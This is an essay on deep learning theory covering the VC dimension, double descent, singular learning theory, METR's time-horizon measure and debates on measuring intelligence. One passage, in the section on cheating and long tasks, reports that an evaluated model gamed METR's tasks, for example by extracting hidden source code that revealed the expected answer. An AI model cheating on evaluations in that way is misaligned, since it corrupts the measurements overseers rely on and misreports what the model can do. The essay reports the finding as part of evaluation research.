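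The VC dimension h limits how far the error rate on new examples can exceed the error rate on n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is about √(h/n), which is less than 2 percentage points for lines and 10,000 training points. This guarantee holds for any source of data, as long as the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

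In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using its 50,000 training images. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again. The networks still learned to give every training image its assigned label. A network trained this way classifies about 10 per cent of new images correctly, which is no better than chance. The same kind of network trained on the true labels classified well over 80 per cent of new images correctly.

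The two networks have the same number of parameters and belong to the same family, so BIC's penalty and the VC dimension are the same for both and cannot explain why only one generalises. A family that can fit any labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so √(h/n) is at least 1 and the guarantee allows any error rate. Fitting a few random labellings does not prove that the networks could fit all of them, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + k parameters to fit any labels on n points in k dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000, fewer than many image networks have.

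### Double descent

Classical theory predicts that error on new examples falls as a model gains useful parameters, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how, as more parameters are added, the error peaks near the point where the model has just enough to fit the training data perfectly, then often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent, and other researchers have since found it in deep networks.

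A linear model with one training example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but noise has changed the example's label to 1. If the model has a single input, and its value in this example is 0.1, the only weight that fits is 10. The model then predicts 10 for a new example with an input of 1.

Now suppose the model has 100 inputs, each of them 1 or −1. Many sets of weights fit the example, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. On a new example with random signs, the hundred contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.1. The extra parameters have spread the noise over many small weights, so it does little harm. They could weaken a real signal in the same way, so the size of the second descent depends on the data and on which of the many perfect fits training finds,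 neither of which is determined by the number of parameters.

### Volume instead of a count

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures the complexity of a solution relative to the data. In this theory, a model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the optimum. Otherwise it is singular. The formula y = (a + b)x is singular because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Neural networks have many such redundancies. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's predictions.

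Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, argues that AI's theoretical core has always been statistical. For example, he describes a deep network as a stack of generalised linear models, the standard regression models. The comparison is fair, but stacking also takes networks outside the classical statistical theory. Stacking two copies of the regular model y = wx gives y = w₁w₂x, which is singular.

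Bayesian statisticians compare models by their free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. Watanabe's central result is an approximation to it for large n:

$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

Here φ(w) is the prior, the weight on each setting before any data arrive, and w* is the best setting. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. BIC is the special case where λ = d/2 and m = 1.

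Both numbers come from the volume of good parameters. If V(ε) is the volume of the region where the expected loss is within ε of its minimum, then for small ε

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

In a regular model, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimum. The region therefore extends a distance proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent λ is thus d/2, half the parameter count. If the loss is flat in some direction or rises more slowly than a square, the region is wider in that direction. More settings are then nearly as good as the best one, so λ is smaller than d/2 and specifying a good enough setting takes less information.

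### Two parameters that cost less than one

Suppose that y = w₁w₂x and the correct output is always 0. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss above its minimum is w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross along the two axes. If both parameters run from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is

$$V(\epsilon) = 4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$$

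For small ε the logarithm dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22, so the penalty is 4.61 − 2.22, or about 2.4. A regular model with two parameters, such as one with the loss w₁² + w₂², has a penalty of 9.2, and even a regular model with one parameter has a penalty of 4.6.

When ε is 1/10,000, the cross-shaped region fills 5.6 per cent of the square, and the disc around a regular optimum fills 0.008 per cent. The negative logarithms of these shares are 2.9 and 9.5. They are close to the two penalties, which omit terms that stay roughly constant as n grows.

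When a loss is a product of powers of the parameters, we can find λ from the exponents without calculating an area. With a uniform prior, a parameter raised to the power k contributes 1/k, and λ is the smallest of these values. This rule appears in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), which gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two parameters. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) defines the multiplicity m as the number of parameters that attain the smallest value. In w₁²w₂², both parameters contribute 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In w₁²w₂⁴, they contribute 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Most losses are not products of powers, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees a change of coordinates that brings them to this form, so λ is always a ratio of whole numbers.

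Unlike the parameter count, λ depends on what the model has to learn. If the correct output in the example is 2x instead of 0, the best settings lie on the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 2. Then λ is still 1/2 but m is 1, and the penalty for the same model is 4.6 instead of 2.4. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a rule for computing λ in polynomial networks. At suitably well-behaved points, one subtracts the dimensions of the network's symmetries from its number of parameters and halves the result. The same calculation works here. One can double w₁ and halve w₂ without changing the output, so the two parameters have one dimension of symmetry, and λ is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2.

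The learning coefficient, λ, also indicates how well a Bayesian learner will generalise. After n training examples, the learner's expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*). A network with a million parameters but a λ of 50 would have an expected excess loss of only about 0.005 after 10,000 examples. In principle, λ could be low for a network that has learned to recognise frogs and high for one that has memorised random labels, even if the two have the same design.

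### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it for one trained solution at a time by disturbing the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. Starting from the trained parameters w*, they let the parameters wander at random, with one pull towards lower loss and another back towards the start. The estimate is

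$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average over the random walk, and a smaller β lets the parameters wander further. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so a rise in the average loss from 0.500 to 0.546 gives an estimate of 50. If many changes to the parameters have no effect, the loss rises less and the estimate is lower.

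The usual way to generate the walk is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at each step. SGLD requires choosing the step size, the strength of the pull and the length of the walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, ran eight walks of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed level.

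Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which are larger versions of y = w₁w₂x, with matrices in place of the two weights. Theorists know the exact λ for these networks, and the estimates matched it well for models with up to 100 million parameters. No exact value was available for ResNet18, an image network. In that network, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

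### Compression and grokking

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on larger models. They rounded the parameters of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to a limited number of evenly spaced values. Then they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. If ε is the rise one will tolerate, their theory predicts that each parameter needs about

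$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits. For ε = 1/1,024, a regular model needs 5 bits per parameter, and a model whose λ is a tenth of its parameter count needs 1.

Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is encouraging, because rounding doesn't involve a random walk. But both quantities increase during training, so they would correlate somewhat even if they were barely related, and the linear fits leave out some stages of training. The researchers also fitted the number of values, whereas the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits. Other kinds of compression mostly gave the expected trend, but less regularly.

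Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use λ to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and begins to generalise much later, often abruptly. Their networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p, and each hidden neuron squares its input. Under certain conditions, they can calculate λ exactly. Each hidden neuron contributes (number of weights − 1)/2, up to a ceiling that depends on the task. The one is subtracted because of a scaling symmetry. With p = 7, a neuron has 21 weights and contributes 10.

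On their account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Estimates of λ from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation, which a parameter count could not do because it stays the same throughout training. The networks are small and the task is artificial, so we don't yet know how well the account applies to language models.

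### From Bayesian averages to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps every parameter setting and weights each by how well it explains the data. Gradient descent instead follows a path to a single setting. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as determining which of several algorithms with equal loss gets the most Bayesian weight, but the formula doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that algorithm.

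The formula can also predict sudden changes that have no direct counterpart in an ordinary training run. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10 and an average loss of 0.500, and another has a λ of 20 and a loss of 0.495. With n examples, the second solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.005n relative to the first, while its extra complexity raises it by 10 log n. The simpler solution has the lower free energy up to about 20,000 examples, and the more accurate one does beyond that. This switch happens as the amount of data grows, whereas grokking happens while a network trains repeatedly on the same data.

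Cullen and colleagues use λ to rank the solutions and leave the dynamics of training to determine when a network moves from one to another. They defend the Bayesian approach by arguing that noisy gradient descent often behaves approximately like sampling from a Bayesian distribution. This is a reasonable defence of using λ as a description, but it does not provide a theory of training.

### How reliable are the estimates?

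In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that existing proofs of SGLD's correctness as a sampler rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks. When they tested five sampling methods on these networks, each gave the right λ on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its runs failed. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each parameter's step, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and failed more obviously when the step was too large.

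Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most redundant solutions but was accurate at typical ones, while two adaptive methods overestimated it at typical ones. A researcher who does not know how redundant a language model's solution is therefore cannot tell which correction to apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that, in a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning.

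The choice of β is another difficulty, because researchers often use values other than 1/log n to make the random walk behave better, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains. The estimates are also likely to have a bias that depends on the step size and does not disappear with more data, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). The size of this bias is an open problem. For now it is safer to compare estimates made with the same settings, such as those from successive stages of one training run, than to rely on any single value.

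### Can a unit be a fraction?

A unit of measurement can be divided into fractions, as a litre can. λ itself is a quantity, not a unit. Lau and colleagues point out that it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A regular parameter needs half a bit per halving, and the loss w₁²w₂⁴ needs a quarter of a bit. Cullen and colleagues use 2λ as an effective number of dimensions, which makes one regular parameter the unit. The w₁²w₂⁴ model then has half a dimension, which is odd but usable.

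Constituents come in whole numbers, so no molecule contains half an oxygen atom. Chemists did accept an atomic weight of about 35.5 for chlorine, but atomic weight is a measured property of atoms, not a count of them. The learning coefficient is also a measured property rather than a count of constituents.

The learning coefficient also cannot be divided among the parameters the way a count can. When the loss is a sum of parts that share no parameters, their coefficients add, so each parameter in w₁² + w₂² contributes 1/2 to a total of 1. In w₁²w₂² the total is only 1/2, and there is no fact about which parameter it belongs to. The learning coefficient therefore measures the complexity of a whole solution without identifying its parts, so researchers who want a constituent unit will need another way to find one.

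### What statistics has yet to supply

Exact values of λ are known for only a few models, including mixture models, factor analysis and deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound for three-layer networks with a broad class of activation functions. Statisticians would need exact values for networks closer to language models, or at least estimates with a proven margin of error. They would also need results for realistic amounts of data, because the free-energy formula becomes exact only as n grows without limit.

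It is also unclear whether λ is the right measure of complexity. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any precise notion of complexity, and mention program length, circuit size and the size of the weights as candidates. They think answering such questions will require close study of the training process.

The largest gap is the lack of a theory of the structure in natural data. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for six of the eight possible strings of three binary digits. The other two have four possible combinations of labels, and if all four are equally likely, no method gets more than one of the two right on average. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a learning method that works on arbitrary data. Networks that succeed must exploit regularities that photographs, speech and text share.

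Low complexity alone cannot explain that success, because λ measures simplicity relative to a particular design. In the model y = w₁w₂x, the easiest function to learn is y = 0. If the model is instead y = (7 + w₁w₂)x, the easiest is y = 7x. The mathematics is equally valid for both, so only facts about the data can show which design will generalise better from a few examples.

Simon and colleagues mention several known regularities in data, including the power law in word frequencies. Images and sounds have similar patterns at different scales, and both text and images seem to have parts within parts. They ask whether a small set of such statistics would be enough to predict what a network learns, and whether the set changes during training. They answer the objection that researchers need a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning by saying that both are necessary.

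A theory of data would have to explain scaling laws. If λ were fixed, an excess loss of λ/n would fall to a tenth with ten times as much data, but in language models the part of the loss due to limited data falls much more slowly. For λ/n to match this slower fall, λ would have to grow with the amount of text, at the same rate as epiplexity does under a scaling law, presumably because more text makes finer patterns worth learning.

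## Human task time as a unit of ability

Epiplexity and the learning coefficient describe what training has put into a network, but an employer can't use either to determine whether the network can fix a fault in a payroll program. The employer can test this by giving the network the task and marking the result, as examiners do with people. The examiner doesn't need to know what happens inside the network, but does have to choose a unit for the marks.

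### What a scale must have

Finishing places in a race give only an order. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second, and the runner-up may have beaten the next runner by a minute, so the difference between two places doesn't measure the gap between the runners. The Celsius scale has equal intervals as well as an order. Warming from 10 to 20 °C is the same rise as warming from 20 to 30 °C, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where these temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 68 and 50 °F. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or temperature in kelvins.

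Claims about AI often depend on more than a ranking of systems by ability. Saying that progress is slowing down compares intervals, and saying that a system is "ten times more capable" states a ratio. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure of AI supports either kind of statement. If you get 6 out of 10 in a maths test and I get 4, the result suggests that you are better at maths, but nobody would conclude that you are 50 per cent better because you have 50 per cent more marks. An imperfect test can usually put people in roughly the right order, but the sizes of the gaps between their marks are meaningful only if marks and ability have an almost lawlike relationship.

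### The logit

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a way of getting equal intervals out of test results in 1960. His model gives each person an ability a and each question a difficulty d on the same scale. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, the logarithm is natural, and the unit of the scale is the logit. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance. One more logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a second logit raises it to 88 per cent.

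Suppose Ann has an ability of 2 and Ben has 1. On a question of difficulty 1, Ann succeeds 73 per cent of the time and Ben 50 per cent. On a question of difficulty 3, their chances are 27 and 12 per cent. Ann's odds of success are 2.72 times Ben's on both questions, so this comparison, unlike one based on marks out of ten, doesn't depend on which question the examiner picked.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar model to combine many AI benchmarks, first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, and Lewis explains that only the scale changed. He also doubts that equal intervals on the scale represent equal differences in ability. The model assumes that the same S-shaped curve connects ability to success on every question, but other curves can fit the results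 about as well and space the abilities differently. If the shape of the curve can vary between benchmarks, the results determine only the order of the abilities. The logit is therefore well defined within the Rasch model, but whether it measures equal amounts of ability depends on whether the model is true.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing a test. In 2007 they described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that acts and receives rewards. Their measure is

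$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program 1/32, so simpler environments get more weight.

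Nobody can compute this number. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single weight cannot be computed in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

The measure also depends on the programming language, and the choice matters more here than it does for long strings because the shortest programs get most of the weight. Suppose one agent gets full reward only in the 3-bit environment above, and another only in the 5-bit one. The first agent scores four times as high, but the second would in a language that swapped the two lengths. The formula has a true zero and gives every agent a number, but someone still has to decide which environments count as simple.

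### Timing people to measure machines

METR, a research non-profit, uses a more practical unit. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and describes an AI system by the length of task it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and called this length the system's time horizon.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the answer automatically. Looking up a fact takes a person a few minutes. One of the longest tasks, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts nearly 24 hours, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The people who set the times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion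 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR has no usable timings for 29 per cent of tasks and relies mainly on an expert's estimate for those, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

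$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The coefficient β is the number of logits lost each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and researchers can read off an 80% horizon in the same way. If β is the same for every system, this is the Rasch model with one change: the difficulty of a question comes from a clock instead of from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

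### Working out the curve for one model

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's original figures were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve of success rate against task time. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, or 1.39 logits, and a 50% success rate is 0 logits. Success therefore falls by 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 logits, with each doubling of task time.

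An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, which lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.30 and gives a predicted success rate of 43%. The curve is quite flat, since doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. A model with a horizon of about five hours should therefore still complete many tasks that take a person a full working day, but fail a fifth of those that take half an hour.

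The same calculation gives a different slope for OpenAI's GPT-5, which loses about 0.56 logits per doubling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that its horizons on the original suite were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success, GPT-5 | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

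At a 50 per cent success rate, Opus 4.5 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5, but at 80 per cent their horizons are almost the same, so whether Opus 4.5 is twice as able depends on the success rate chosen. Their curves of success rate against task length cross at about 20 minutes, which can't happen under the Rasch model. The crossing may well be noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all systems the same slope usually predicts results on unseen tasks better than fitting each slope separately.

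A system can have a 50 per cent success rate because it reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore comes from properties of the tasks other than their length.

### Hours of difficulty do not add up

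Task lengths don't add up like the lengths of rods laid end to end. METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The fitted curve has the same peculiarity. If a task of 9 hours 38 minutes consisted of two independent halves of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 would complete both 25 per cent of the time, but the curve predicts 40 per cent. Clock time has a true zero and can be added, but neither property carries over to the difficulty METR uses it to represent.

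Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and let difficulty vary with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for the systems. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures, and most of the improvement came from systems whose horizons fell in or near the flat stretch.

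They also plotted each system's ability in logits, without converting it to time. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis. So exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in logits are two descriptions of the same results. Lewis points out that, measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, is larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, the step is a little over one. The data don't determine which description gives the true size of the step.

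### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what one does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
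|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

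Even an honest model can become too capable for the task suite to measure precisely. To locate the point of 50 per cent success, researchers need tasks on both sides of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest they had. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for the model's 50 per cent point ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It could add longer tasks, but several experts would need days or weeks to time each one. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time is not guaranteed to continue for longer tasks.

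METR has since changed its approach. To evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

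### Hours of what?

The time a task takes people reflects how hard it is for them, but not necessarily how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a pocket calculator almost no time. People recognise a friend's face at once, but engineers needed decades to build a machine that could. Marcus considers the whole premise flawed, partly for this reason. He goes too far, since human time predicts AI success fairly well across METR's software tasks. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the correlation between human time and AI success was low.

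In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, too many of them from its own network. METR had already listed the main ways its tasks differ from real work, such as being scored automatically and not involving other people. It also reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

A horizon in hours is incomplete unless one also says which tasks it refers to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon between two and three hours, far below even the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing certain kinds of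 code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But OpenAI estimated the task lengths rather than timing them, and a lower result on messier work doesn't make METR's result on tidy work wrong. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### One intelligence or many

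Whether those differences are a nuisance or central depends on one's view of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places researchers on a spectrum between two positions. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, so the systems can be ranked by it. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each suited to its own environment, with no common scale. Legg and Hutter are on the realist side because their weights assume that more success in one environment can make up for less in another.

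Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist concludes that which navigator is best depends on the place. A realist replies that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, using different approximations. The pluralist answers that observers have imposed the description "planning a path" on the ant.

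Oldenburg and colleagues note that if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, as the pluralist holds, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also note that a realist who cites physics, where universal laws underlie many different phenomena, is assuming that intelligence has universal building blocks, which the pluralist denies.

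The best evidence for realism is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the same holds for AI models on benchmarks. Psychologists summarise the human pattern with a single number, g. But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. One number can therefore summarise performance well without corresponding to any single thing inside the system.

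Experiments could test part of this dispute. If intelligence were one quantity, a system that does better than another on one kind of task should usually do better on others, allowing for chance. Researchers could check how often the order of two systems reverses between kinds of task. If reversals were rare, a single scale would lose little, but if they were common, researchers would need several scales, each with its own unit. OpenAI's range from 79 to 25 per cent is weaker evidence and can't settle the question, because some kinds of work may be harder for every system.

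### Starting from a thermometer

A time horizon uses human task time to measure a whole system's performance on a set of tasks, so even a better measurement can't identify what the system is built from. A model with a four-hour horizon does not contain four one-hour pieces, and connecting two models with one-hour horizons doesn't produce a model with a two-hour horizon. Two models could also reach the same horizon through entirely different internal mechanisms.

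The study of heat shows that a science can begin with such a unit anyway. Early thermometers had the same defects as time horizons. If makers marked a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one with 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol read about 44 when the mercury read 50. Nobody could tell which liquid expanded evenly, because checking required a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a theory of heat by testing whether thermometers of the same kind still agreed with each other when he varied details such as the type of glass. Air thermometers agreed best.

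AI researchers could run a similar check by having two groups independently build suites, using different tasks and timing different people, and then comparing the horizons. METR (2026) ran a weaker check when it enlarged its suite in January. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the new suite was an extension of the old one, and the intervals were wide.

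Physicists' thermometers gave different sizes for the same temperature interval, but they nearly always put two baths in the same order of warmth. Water thermometers were an exception, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, which was a good reason not to use them. AI researchers may not have such a consistent ordering to build on. If pluralists are right, different intelligence tests rank systems in different orders, and no amount of care in building the tests will produce a single scale.

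Thermometers became scientifically important when people used them to find laws. Around 1760 Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. The heat needed to melt ice would warm the same weight of water by about 80 °C, so heat and temperature had to be different quantities. Black didn't need to know what heat was made of, and many who built on his work wrongly believed it was a fluid.

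The best-known regularity is that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster more recently. This relates the horizon to the date, so it describes how fast the industry is progressing, not how any one system works. Black's discovery connected temperature to something he could measure separately. The equivalent for AI would relate a system's horizon to, say, its loss or its training compute, and would have to hold for models from different developers and for tasks that nobody had used to find the relation.

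## Learning mechanics: a theory that starts from aggregate quantities

The science of heat that Black helped to begin produced one of its most useful laws before anyone knew what heat was. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of a given amount of heat. He concluded that there is an upper limit, and that it depends only on the temperatures of the engine's hot and cold sides. In modern terms, which William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius supplied some decades later, the limit is

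$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with both temperatures in kelvins. Between 500 K and 300 K it is 1 − 300/500, or 40 per cent. An engineer who replaces the steam with air or alcohol vapour can't do any better.

To see why, consider an ideal engine, meaning one that can also run in reverse. It takes 1,000 joules of heat from the hot side, turns 400 into work and passes 600 to the cold side. In reverse, it uses 400 joules of work to put 1,000 joules of heat back into the hot side. Suppose a second engine could get 500 joules of work from the same heat. It could run the ideal engine in reverse, restore all the heat taken from the hot side, and have 100 joules of work left over from every cycle. Carnot's limit survived even though his explanation of why this is impossible relied on a mistaken theory of heat. He believed that heat was a fluid and that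 an engine passes all of it on, as a mill passes on its water, so the extra 100 joules would come from nothing. They would actually come from the cold side, which is also impossible because no machine can do work simply by cooling a single body.

In the second half of the century, James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs worked out how heat behaves if it is the motion of molecules. The theory of engines had been developed without this knowledge of particles, but their theory, statistical mechanics, explained much that thermodynamics could not. For example, someone who knows only thermodynamics has to measure how much heat it takes to warm helium by one degree. Statistical mechanics lets us calculate the answer, about 12.5 joules for 4 grams at constant volume, from the fact that helium consists of single atoms moving in three dimensions.

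### The programme and its evidence

Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks that deals mainly in aggregate quantities, and they call it learning mechanics. Like LeCun, they cite the steam engine as a precedent. The fourteen researchers include Eric Michaud, who proposed the theory of quanta. Just as forces move objects through space in ordinary mechanics, the gradient moves a network's parameters through the space of possible settings during training, until they settle near a low point of the loss.

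They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases simple enough to solve exactly | Linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide layers | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws for aggregate quantities | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
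| Settings that researchers can study separately | Learning rate and network width | The Reynolds number |
| Behaviour that recurs in different systems | Similar representations in different networks | Materials that change phase in the same way |

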